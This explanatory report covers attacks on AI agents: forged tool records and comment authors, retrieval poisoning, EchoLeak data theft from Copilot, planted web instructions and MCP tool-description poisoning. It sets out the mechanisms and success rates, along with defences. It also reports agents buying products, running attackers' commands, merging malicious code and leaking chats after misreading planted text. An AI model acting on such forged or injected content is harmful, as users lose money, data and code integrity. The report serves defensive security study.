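The first targets were three web agents: Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. In these agents, software gives the model a list of the text and buttons on a page, each with an identifier, and keeps a private table that links each identifier to the real item. To click something, the model outputs its identifier, and the software looks up the item and clicks it. In the demonstration, the user asked only for a summary of a product's reviews. One review contained text that looked like the list entry for a harmless button but had the identifier of the button that placed an order. The model used that identifier to try to open what appeared to be more review text. The software looked it up in the table, which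 had not been tampered with, and bought the product.

All three agents numbered the items in order, so an attacker could predict which number the purchase button would get. The attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, because Atlas gave each item a random identifier.

In the second demonstration, an attacker forged the author of a comment. Developers often discuss errors on a project's public page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone can reply there, so a careful user tells the agent to apply only the fix that the project's maintainer suggested. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, generally refused commands from strangers when given this instruction. But when a stranger's comment included text that looked like a second comment by a maintainer, the agents ran the stranger's command on the developer's machine. The instruction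 made the agents' decision depend on the author's name, which the model read from text the attacker had written.

Forged authorship also worked in everyday settings. ChatGPT and Claude, connected to email, named the wrong person when a user asked who had sent a message. Claude Code, connected to Slack, attributed sensitive content to a channel's administrator when an ordinary member had posted it.

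In the third demonstration, a faked record of earlier steps led the same coding agents to merge a malicious change. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, with a description that the proposer writes. An agent reviewing one normally reads the description, then calls a tool to fetch the code. Here the description contained a forged record of that tool call, with harmless code as its result. The agent treated the record as real, judged the harmless code safe, and merged the actual change without fetching it.

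Forging a tool call lets an attacker fake much more than forging a name or a button does. The attacker can invent the result of a check that never took place, including any trusted value that such a result would contain. Choi and colleagues suggest that invented price comparisons could mislead a shopping agent in the same way.

### Why user approval failed

The products did ask their users for permission. According to Choi and colleagues, the message in Claude in Chrome said that the agent wanted to click on the site, but not which item or why. FPT IS instead describes the user approving a plan that Claude draws up before it reads the page. The two accounts may reflect different versions or settings. In both, the user did not see that a purchase was coming.

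The coding agents showed the actual command before running it, with a short explanation. For the forged comment, Claude Code explained that the maintainer had suggested the command. For the pull request, the message identified the change by number but gave no details of the code.

When users approve an action this way, they judge whether it is sensible, and given what the model had read, it was. The premises were wrong, but the user saw them only through the agent's account. A developer who opened the pull request and read the code could have caught the forgery, but as Choi and colleagues point out, that defeats the purpose of having an agent review it. They infer from the wording of the messages that users would probably approve, but did not test this with users. Some developers would surely hesitate before installing a package they had never heard of.

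A more cautious model can also notice an attack too late. In a repeat of the shopping attack that FPT IS describes, Claude Opus 4.8 clicked the disguised button before it recognised the trick. It then identified the planted review and refused to press "OK" in the box that followed, but the order had already gone through and the box was only a receipt.

### What the vendors did

The researchers reported the attacks to the vendors in January 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged them, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper came out six months later. In *Agent Data Injection*, a short post published that July, Choi wrote that the shopping attack still worked in Claude's browser agent with the latest models, including Claude Opus 4.8. FPT IS adds that it also worked with Claude Sonnet 5. Choi told *The Hacker News*, a security news site, that the team had "not been informed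 of any fix, whether shipped or planned". At that point, nobody had reported an attack of this kind outside research.

eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that all three large vendors have since patched their coding agents, but those patches were for other vulnerabilities that researchers presented in August.

### How often models misread the data

To measure how often such attacks work, Choi and colleagues built a test of 157 cases in which a model reads one tool result and answers a question about it, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar holds. In 112 cases the data was JSON containing calendar events, files, emails, comments, bug reports or reviews of academic papers. Most of it came from real services, with personal details removed. The other 45 cases used synthetic web page data in Nanobrowser's format. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained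 the attacker's value.

The six models all date from the second half of 2025:

| Model | Attack success, JSON | Attack success, web page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The JSON rates are close together, with at most 13 cases separating the best and worst models. On web page data, the models differ widely. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did much better than the smaller models from the same companies, while GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5-mini. FPT IS reports that the researchers think a stronger model won't fix the vulnerability because it reads page structure in the same way. The July repeat supports this view, since newer models could still fall for the attack, but it doesn't include a rate, and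 the spread in the table leaves room for models to improve.

Two variations show what the models were responding to. In the first, the researchers replaced the forged delimiters with other characters, some that looked like the real ones and some unrelated. GPT-5.2's error rate on JSON hardly changed, at between 35.8% and 43.3%. On web page data, where the standard attack could use genuine delimiters, substitutes reduced the success rate from 100% to between 20.0% and 53.3%. Exact delimiters therefore helped when the attacker could use them, but the attack could work without them.

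In the second variation, the forged JSON fields no longer formed a complete record, and the attack's success rate fell from 31.3–43.3% to 11.8–20.0% across the six models. A coherent overall structure therefore mattered a good deal, as we would expect if models infer boundaries from the whole pattern. The drop also partly answers the worry that the models were just credulous, since a model that believed whatever it read should have been less affected by the change. But the test didn't include the same false claim in an ordinary sentence, so it can't show how many of the remaining successes came from misread structure.

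Models make mistakes with this kind of data even when nobody is attacking them. Without any forgery, the six models answered 81.2–84.8% of the JSON questions correctly. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025), which inspired the design of this test, tried 15 models on JSON tool results and found the task difficult even for the leading models of the time. The way a model processed the data could change its performance by 3% to 50%.

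Choi and colleagues also tested whole agents on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, using GPT-5.2. With no added defence, 49.1% of 108 forgeries succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 injected instructions. Training a model to ignore commands in tool results evidently gives little protection against forged records. The size of the gap is less certain, because the researchers wrote the forgeries for this study, whereas the injected instructions came from a public 2024 benchmark that developers have had time to prepare for.

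### Changing the format

If a model can't reliably tell real delimiters from imitations, developers can make the real structure harder to imitate or remove the characters needed to imitate it. Choi and colleagues tested both options on the same six models.

To make the structure harder to imitate, they added six random characters to every JSON field name and told the model to trust only fields with the right ending. On web page data, they replaced the numbered identifiers with random ones, as ChatGPT Atlas does. To remove the raw material for forgeries, they stripped quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from every field that outsiders could write. The last two columns give the share of questions that the models answered correctly when there was no attack:

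| Format | Attack success, JSON | Attack success, web | Correct answers, JSON | Correct answers, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 31.3–43.3% | 33.3–100% | 81.2–84.8% | 97.8–100% |
| Random identifiers, attacker makes no guess | 0–3.0% | 0% | 74.1–83.9% | 97.8–100% |
| Random identifiers, attacker guesses correctly | 0–3.0% | 60.0–100% | as above | as above |
| Delimiters stripped | 0–3.0% | 0–26.7% | 67.9–72.3% | 67.2–80.6% |

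Random identifiers worked well and had almost no effect on most models' accuracy. The exceptions were on JSON, where Claude Opus 4.5 lost about seven percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about five.

On web pages, the protection worked only while the identifiers stayed secret. When the attacker had the correct identifier, the attack worked again, and for four of the six models it succeeded more often than against ordinary numbers. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 33.3% to 73.3%. Perhaps the odd-looking identifier made the forged entry seem more authentic, though the test can't confirm that. An attacker is very unlikely to guess the identifier if the software generates a new one each time, because six lower-case letters or digits allow about two billion combinations.

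The JSON results are more puzzling, because a correct guess gained the attacker almost nothing. Choi and colleagues take this as confirmation that the defence is effective, but if a forgery with the right ending still fails, the secret ending can't be the whole explanation. The added instruction may have made the models more attentive to structure in general. The researchers don't report testing the instruction without the random endings, which would have shown how much each contributed.

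The method also can't protect loosely formatted text, which has no named fields or numbered items to attach the random characters to, and it does little when the agent processes a list as a whole. In the AgentDojo tasks, random field names lowered the success rate of forgeries from 49.1% to 28.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still worked had added an extra entry to a list, such as a payment that never took place. An agent asked for the total added up everything, including the entry with the wrong field names.

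Stripping delimiters was a much worse tradeoff. It stopped nearly all the JSON attacks, but accuracy without an attack fell by roughly 10 to 17 percentage points on JSON and 17 to 31 points on web page data. An SQL injection filter can look for the few characters that SQL treats as special, but models accept so many substitutes for delimiters that a filter has to remove a wide range of characters, including some that web addresses and file paths need. Maria's assistant might then be safe from a forged email but unable to open the link to her invoice.

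Both methods still rely on the model to decide which values are genuine. Most of the whole-agent defences that Choi and colleagues tried also let forgeries through. Software can instead keep its own record of which names, addresses and account numbers came from trusted fields, as the defence *SPILLWAY* (2026) does.

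## How do retrieved documents mislead agents?

A planted document can cause an agent to give a false answer even if the agent correctly reads it as one document among several. A forged record, by contrast, works only if the model misreads where one field ends and another begins. The search software has to retrieve the planted document before the agent can read it, so the attack begins with that software.

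### From index to context

Suppose Maria asks her assistant how long the guarantee on her boiler lasts, and the assistant can search a large collection of product manuals, reviews and forum posts. Before she asked, software had cut the collection into passages, often of about a hundred words, and run each one through an encoder, a model that turns a text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts about similar things get similar embeddings. The stored embeddings make up the index.

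The assistant now writes a search query, and an encoder turns that into an embedding too. The software compares it with the embeddings in the index. In the notation of Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, slightly simplified, a passage T gets this score for a question Q:

```
score(Q, T) = similarity( f_Q(Q), f_T(T) )
```

Here f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and passages. The software ranks the passages by score, takes the top k (often five or ten) and inserts their text into the context. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

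The retrieval score measures how closely a passage matches the question. Unless developers add checks, it doesn't depend on whether the passage is true, who wrote it or when. A forum post that gives the wrong guarantee period can easily outrank the manufacturer's page, because most of that page's hundred words may be about something else.

### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

Zou and colleagues turned this weakness into a mathematical problem. An attacker chooses M questions and a wrong answer R for each, then adds a set of texts Γ to the collection D so as to

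```
maximise   (1/M) · Σ 1[ LLM(Q_i, E(Q_i; D ∪ Γ)) = R_i ]
```

E is the set of k passages the search returns from the enlarged collection, and 1[…] equals 1 when the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 when it doesn't. The expression is the attack success rate over the M questions.

Zou and colleagues set two conditions for each planted text. The retrieval condition is that the text must be among the k passages returned. The generation condition is that the model must give the wrong answer when the planted text is its only context. These conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeated the question would score very highly for retrieval but give the model no answer to adopt. The researchers therefore built each text from two parts, one for each condition.

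In PoisonedRAG's best-known result, the attacker couldn't see the document collection, the model or the retrieval encoders. The attacker planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, and 97% of the attacks succeeded on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. The study covered eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are long out of date. The planted texts stated the wrong answer as fact and contained no commands, so the attack used false data rather than injected instructions.

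The attack was easier than the ratio of five texts to 2.7 million suggests, because a planted text competes only with the few genuine passages that match the same question. Korn (2026) points out in *Architecture Matters* that the search returned only five passages, so the attacker's texts could fill all five places. When they did, nothing in the model's context contradicted the false answer. The 97% figure shows how readily models answer from what they are given, but a model that also sees the correct answer has the different task of choosing between the two.

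### One false passage in ten

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, kept genuine passages in the results. They built POTEMKIN, a test program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return, and used it for more than 11,000 runs on five models from 2024. In the retrieval experiments, the agent judged claims from a fact-checking dataset with the help of ten passages, of which none, one, three or five were false. The table gives the share of verdicts that were wrong, leaving out runs in which the agent declined to give one:

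| Model | No false passages | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 37.3% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 29.3% | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.4% | 33.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.8% | 71.1% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 34.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |
| All five | 7.9% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 57.9% |

The first false passage had most of the misleading effect, and going from three to five added almost nothing overall. The agents evidently didn't take a simple vote across the passages, since that would have ignored a single false one. This is possibly because passages on the right subject often don't settle the question, so one that answers it directly can influence an agent more than nine that don't.

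The researchers later repeated the five-passage test on models from late 2025 and early 2026. Four of the new models have a predecessor in the original group:

| Developer | 2024 model | Wrong verdicts | Newer model | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 58.0% | GPT-5.2 | 39.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% |
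| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% |

Every newer model did better than its predecessor, though still not well. Each had fewer than 100 valid runs. Zhan and colleagues don't report how often the newer models erred without false passages, so it's unclear how many of these mistakes the models would have made anyway.

Zhan and colleagues wrote false passages in the style of a news agency report, an academic text with citations and statistics, and a rumour. The news style misled the agents most often (54.8%), ahead of the academic style (42.4%) and the rumour (36.9%), which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that training has made models less likely to accept overtly persuasive text, but they didn't test this. Another explanation is that a neutral passage looks most like the genuine ones around it. Either way, someone who reviews an agent's sources can't count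 on the false one to stand out.

Another experiment used pairs of claims that differed only in how confidently they were worded, such as "results suggest" and "results prove". Agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of the true claims when the wording was cautious and 6.8% when it was confident. For false claims, the error rates were similar, at 43.1% with cautious wording and 45.7% with confident wording. Zhan and colleagues conclude that an attacker could suppress a true claim by hedging it. This would be a problem in a medical or scientific assistant, but the evidence is weak. The difference on true claims is about ten errors against five across all the models, and the whole increase comes from Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.

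Retrieved documents can mislead a model even when it already knows the right answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), the 2026 model GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of questions correctly without documents. Outdated documents then overrode its correct answers on 74 of 83 medical questions. This happened much less often in law (12 of 46), policy (2 of 15) and programming (2 of 18), although those samples are small. An old guideline left in the index can cause this without any attack.

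It would also be wrong to train models simply to prefer their own knowledge, since developers add retrieval partly because that knowledge goes out of date. When a document contradicts what the model learned in training, either could be older, and a passage without a date doesn't help the model decide which.

### Does searching again help?

A basic RAG system searches once and then answers, while an agent can read the results, reword its query and search for confirmation. Korn tested how much this helps, using GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, and 921 questions from the dataset Zou and colleagues used. Each search returned ten passages, and the attacker had planted one passage per question. Without an attack, a genuine passage with the right answer was always among the top ten.

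Korn compared a plain false statement with a more carefully designed passage, which also dismissed sources giving the right answer as outdated. These success rates cover only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, and only cases in which the search returned the planted passage:

| Planted passage | One search | Agent that can search again |
|---|---|---|
| Plain false statement | 49.3% | 14.9% |
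| False statement that discredits other sources | 81.9% | 43.8% |

The agent was much harder to mislead, but the designed passage still succeeded more than 40% of the time. The search also ranked that passage better, returning it almost every time, compared with about 61.5% of the time for the plain one. Korn found that the attack on other sources contributed more than the better ranking in three of the four system designs tested, including both in the table.

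In the most resistant design, GPT-5-mini wrote code to search and compare about 2,600 passages for each question, and the passage designed to mislead it succeeded 24.4% of the time. Korn can't tell how much of the resistance came from comparing passages systematically and how much came from having so many more genuine ones.

All of these questions concerned facts from Wikipedia, many of which GPT-5-mini may already have known. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) removed the benefit of prior knowledge by using invented facts. Shah and Ozgur generated 15,476 articles on 77 fictional websites and discarded questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching. An agent could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls. In the attacked condition, one detailed false article appeared at the top of the first search results, while all the truthful articles stayed available.

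| Who answered | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

The models date from 2024 and 2025. The human figures come from a small sample in one of the four fictional worlds, and Shah and Ozgur included them mainly to check that the questions were answerable. Still, the human results show that someone using the same search tool could find the truth.

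GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls without the false article and 6.61 with it. It could have searched much further but hardly ever did so in response to the conflict, and the models generally remained confident in their wrong answers. The ability to search again therefore helps only if something prompts the agent to use it.

The drop is larger than Korn's results would suggest, perhaps because Korn's agent could find the right answer in a single passage, whereas Shah and Ozgur's had to piece it together from several articles. Shah and Ozgur also always put the false article first, so the experiment doesn't show how much its position mattered. Their basic prompt didn't tell the agent to seek corroboration, an instruction that a developer of a real research agent would probably include.

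*SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that use retrieval, points out that each additional search also gives an agent another chance to encounter an injected instruction. If each search had an independent 5% chance of returning one, an agent that searched ten times would have about a 40% chance of reading at least one. Further searches can correct a false claim by bringing in better evidence, but they can't undo what an agent has already done in response to an injected instruction.

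Attackers can also plan for agents that search repeatedly. *KidnapRAG* (2026) describes planted documents that work in sequence, each influencing the agent's next step. The study found that repeated searching made agents more resistant to simple poisoning but left them open to these sequential attacks.

### Loops of invented citations

Repeated searching can also waste an agent's effort. Zhan and colleagues tested a trap that, unlike the invented sanitiser in the code graph, works without the model believing it. They added invented papers to a set of 9,878 real ones from Semantic Scholar, a database of academic literature. The invented papers cited one another in loops of two, three or five, so an agent that followed their references would eventually return to where it had started. Each agent had a budget of ten tool calls.

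Among the 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet opened at least one invented paper in 25% of runs, DeepSeek-V3 in 75%, GPT-4o in 95% and Qwen2.5-72B in 96%. After opening one, these models spent 45–73% of their steps on invented papers. The loop's length made almost no difference. Agents fell for more obvious fakes, attributed to suspicious journals, about half as often as convincing ones.

Llama-3-70B hardly used its tools, so its low rate of 6% is weak evidence that it can resist the trap. It both opened a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of 450 runs, and it fell into the trap in 7 of those 8.

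The newer models averaged 72.7%, which Zhan and colleagues describe as essentially unchanged. The four 2024 models that used their tools properly had the same average, but rates for individual developers' models changed substantially in both directions. OpenAI's rate fell from 95% with GPT-4o to 51% with GPT-5.2, while Anthropic's rose from 25% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 58% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's rise may partly reflect more active research, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet was caught in 51% of the runs in which it followed references. Newer models also got out sooner, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wasting about 19% of their steps.

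Zhan and colleagues argue that resisting false passages and avoiding loops are separate abilities. A classifier they trained to predict one kind of failure predicted the other little better than chance, which suggests that different features of the planted material matter in each case. Their results for individual models fit the argument less well, because among the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were misled least often by false passages and also fell into the fewest loops.

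### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw that made Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files, vulnerable to a retrieved message. Researchers at the security company Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025.

The underlying cause was that Copilot placed emails from outsiders in the same context as a company's confidential documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions that looked like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question and its search returned that email, Copilot could follow the instructions. The confidential material was also in the context because Copilot had retrieved it to answer the employee's question.

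As a result, Copilot could put confidential information into a web address in its reply. The employee's software then loaded the address automatically, which sent the information to the attacker without a click. The attack exploited gaps in each of Microsoft's safeguards, which included a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for links in Copilot's replies and limits on which sites the software could contact.

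Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything, and Aim Security published its findings in June. EchoLeak showed that an outsider could steal data through a deployed assistant, but Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings. This is safer but makes the assistant less useful, since one with the same restriction couldn't tell Maria when the plumber was coming.

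### What people have planted on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how often people plant instructions for AI systems. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions. They then reviewed the matches, because many pages contain these phrases only because they discuss prompt injection.

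Researchers confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Those pages belonged to 285 hosts (roughly, websites). The researchers found another 3,312 instructions through two services that scan internet-connected servers. Most of the instructions were copies, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total.

Most of these instructions were not attacks by strangers on someone else's site. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had written 81% of them themselves. Another 18% came from contributors, such as people posting job advertisements, and only 2% from users leaving comments and the like. Across all the sources, the researchers sorted the instructions by apparent purpose, sometimes giving one instruction several labels:

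| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 |
| Change the task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or confidential data | 13 |

Many of these look like publishers' protests against AI companies collecting their work. An instruction to print random numbers is a nuisance to a company gathering training data, but it's much less harmful than an attempt to empty someone's bank account. The promotional group includes 48 attempts to favour a job candidate, the abuse David C gave as an example.

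About 87% of the instructions were invisible to an ordinary reader. They also tended to stay in place. Of the pages for which the researchers found a copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection then.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models would follow 100 of these instructions. They gave each page in four formats to 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and smaller open-weight ones, and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading pages as plain text. In six cases, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

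The format of the page made a noticeable difference:

| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Page snapshot, a structured outline of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Here, the model obeyed hidden instructions less often when the input had more structure. Khodayari and colleagues explain that plain text makes a hidden instruction look like any other sentence, while the other formats preserve signs that it was hidden. The low figures for HTML and full responses are partly misleading because those inputs were often too long for the model to process. Snapshots were rarely too long, so they provide better evidence, although they may omit some hidden text.

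Malicious injections seem to be increasing. According to Khodayari and colleagues, Google found 32% more of them in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google also used Common Crawl, and most of its early matches were harmless discussions of prompt injection. SecurityWeek lists pranks, search engine optimisation and helpful guidance for AI systems among the genuine instructions that remained. The percentage increase doesn't show how many malicious injections there were, and Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying it "did not observe significant amounts of advanced attacks".

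The count by Khodayari and colleagues is a minimum for injected instructions, because their method would miss unfamiliar wording, most other languages, text in images, pages behind a login and pages that show the instruction only to AI agents. The method also can't measure false data, because software can search for the typical phrases of a command, but a page with the wrong guarantee period for a boiler looks like any other page about boilers.

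### From hostile pages to actual losses

Some of the planted instructions are clearly criminal. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. One used fake software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their pages, which had to meet the retrieval condition just as Zou and colleagues' planted texts did.

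Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security company Forcepoint found ten prompt injection payloads aimed at goals such as financial fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani stressed that the danger depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that can only summarise pages poses little risk. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 reported its first sighting of a page designed to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

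A hostile page is evidence of an attempted attack, but to prove harm, investigators also have to show that an agent read the page, acted on it and caused a loss. *SafeSearch* (2025) cites one incident that apparently meets this standard, in which an AI service returned unsafe code because of unreliable search results, causing thousands of dollars in damage. As described, the service relied on a bad source rather than obeying a hidden command, so a search for injected instructions would probably have missed it.

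## How do tools mislead the agents that call them?

Agents can call other tools besides document search. Suppose Maria's assistant can also read her WhatsApp messages and look up what local plumbers charge. The messaging tool may work perfectly and still deliver a stranger's text with a command in it. The price tool may return a wrong figure because its owner is dishonest, someone has tampered with its data, or it has a bug. Either tool's description may also contain instructions for the assistant, which can do harm even if the assistant never uses the tool.

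| What goes wrong | What an attacker has to control | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| An honest tool relays hostile content | Something the tool reads, such as an incoming message | After the call |
| A tool returns false results | The tool or its source of data | After the call |
| A tool's description carries instructions | The description | Before any call |

The table excludes forged records of tool calls, such as the one that led coding agents to merge a malicious change, because no tool produced them.

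### Why a description matters before the first call

A model can choose a sensible tool only if it knows what each one does. When an application connects to an MCP server, which is a program that offers tools, it requests a list of them. Each entry looks something like this:

```json
{
  "name": "plumber_prices",
  "description": "Returns typical call-out charges for plumbers. Ask the user for a postcode if they have not given one.",
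  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "postcode": { "type": "string" } }
  }
}
```

The application puts these entries in the model's context, often in the system prompt. The model therefore reads all of them before every step, including steps that involve other tools. The second sentence of this description is a legitimate instruction, because the tool needs a postcode. But nothing in the format restricts a description to its own tool. The author could just as easily write a rule about sending email, and the model would have to infer that a price tool should not set rules for email.

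In *MCP Security Notification* (2025), Invariant Labs, which makes security software for agents, introduced the name "tool poisoning" for hiding malicious instructions in a tool's description. *Jumping the line* (2025), published the same month by Trail of Bits, another security company, points out that many safeguards start too late. An application may ask for the user's approval before the agent calls a tool, but by then the model has already read the description. Syed and Yasaei's tests suggested that models may also give tool descriptions more weight than tool results.

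### The WhatsApp demonstration

Six days after naming the attack, Invariant Labs demonstrated it on a real product in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The researchers connected the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to two MCP servers: a legitimate one that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and a malicious one that offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day.

The fact-of-the-day tool had a harmless description when the user installed and approved it. The second time the server started, it replaced that description with one containing a false technical rule that WhatsApp messages had to go to a different number with earlier messages attached. When the user next sent a message, the agent followed the rule and used the legitimate WhatsApp tool to send the chat history in its context to the attacker, without ever calling the fact-of-the-day tool.

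Several ordinary protections made no difference. WhatsApp encrypts messages between devices, but the agent had already read them in plain text. Running the attacker's server in isolation wouldn't have helped either, because the server only had to supply a description. Cursor asked the user to confirm the outgoing message, but the confirmation box showed a bare phone number and the first word of the message, with the rest out of sight to the right. Scrolling would have revealed the stolen text, but few people scroll through a message they think they just dictated.

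The post gives no success rate and doesn't name the model, so it shows that the attack could work in a 2025 product but not how reliably.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed the malicious server and sent the user a WhatsApp message instead. The legitimate tool returned this message in its list of chats, and the agent leaked the user's contacts. The wording from the first experiment failed, and the attack worked only after the researchers made their message look like the end of a chat record, an early use of forged structure to support an injected instruction. Invariant Labs suggests this attack was harder because models may have learned in training to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, and because results are less prominent in the context.

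### How often poisoned descriptions work

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of attack in *MCPTox*. They took 353 tools from 45 MCP servers in actual use and wrote 1,348 test cases, drafting them with language models and checking each by hand. In every case, the model's context listed a server's genuine tools and one poisoned tool, and the user made an ordinary request. An attack succeeded if the model responded with a call to a genuine tool that did what the attacker wanted. As in the WhatsApp demonstration, the poisoned tool didn't have to run.

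The researchers tested 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier. They ran four of them both with and without reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, which made 20 settings. On average, 36.5% of attacks succeeded. The success rate ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for o1-mini.

Attacks succeeded most often, 46.7% of the time, when they changed a detail of a call that the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email. Attacks that made the model call an unrelated tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user had asked for something the poisoned tool claimed to do, and 26.7% of the time otherwise. Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest that a changed detail is harder to detect because the call still matches the request.

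Models almost never recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned description, but in 18.9% of failures it called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers counted these calls as failures because they are easier to notice, so the 36.5% average success rate understates how often poisoned descriptions changed what models did. However, the test ended with the model's proposed call, which a real application might have asked the user to approve.

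Wang, Gao and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable, because the attack exploits their ability to follow instructions. Their results for the four Qwen3 models support part of this conclusion:

| Model | Attack success without reasoning | Attack success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
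| Qwen3-235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made every model much easier to attack. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack, since the 14-billion-parameter model was safer than the smallest one, and the largest was safer than the 32-billion one. The low attack success rates may not indicate good judgement, because a model that makes little use of tool descriptions will not follow malicious rules in them, and probably won't follow some legitimate ones either.

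Claude 3.7 Sonnet's resistance seems to have depended heavily on wording. The researchers repeated the tests with two kinds of added emphasis common in prompt injection. Across all models, the additions raised the attack success rate by only two or three percentage points. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of them cut the success rate of altered-detail attacks from 47.7% to 6.4%, while the other raised it to 53.7%. The model may have learned to resist one familiar style of attack without learning to reject rules that a tool has no authority to set.

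Wording also affects any comparison between attacks in tool descriptions and attacks in tool results. Wang, Gao and colleagues took commands from InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark that hides them in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions instead. Against Qwen3-8B with reasoning, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. The researchers suggest this is because a tool result is the newest and most prominent text in the context, whereas a description is one of many and needs to specify when its rule applies.

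Invariant Labs proposed nearly the opposite, that descriptions are the more prominent of the two. Both groups found that an attack written for one location failed in the other, so neither result shows that one location is more dangerous in general.

### What clients and the protocol have changed since

The WhatsApp attack relied on an application that didn't tell its user when a tool's description changed. Descriptions can still change without the user being told. Microsoft (2026) described an agent that helps a finance team with invoices, using a third-party tool to check suppliers' bank details. Someone edits the tool's description but leaves its name and summary alone. Unless the company has set up its system to require new approval, the edited description takes effect at once. When an analyst then asks a routine question, the agent sends the tool a summary of unpaid invoices along with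 the bank details. The analyst receives a normal answer, and every step is within the agent's permissions.

Microsoft advises companies to review a changed tool description as strictly as they would a changed system prompt. It reports that attackers used such techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but it names no victims and gives no count.

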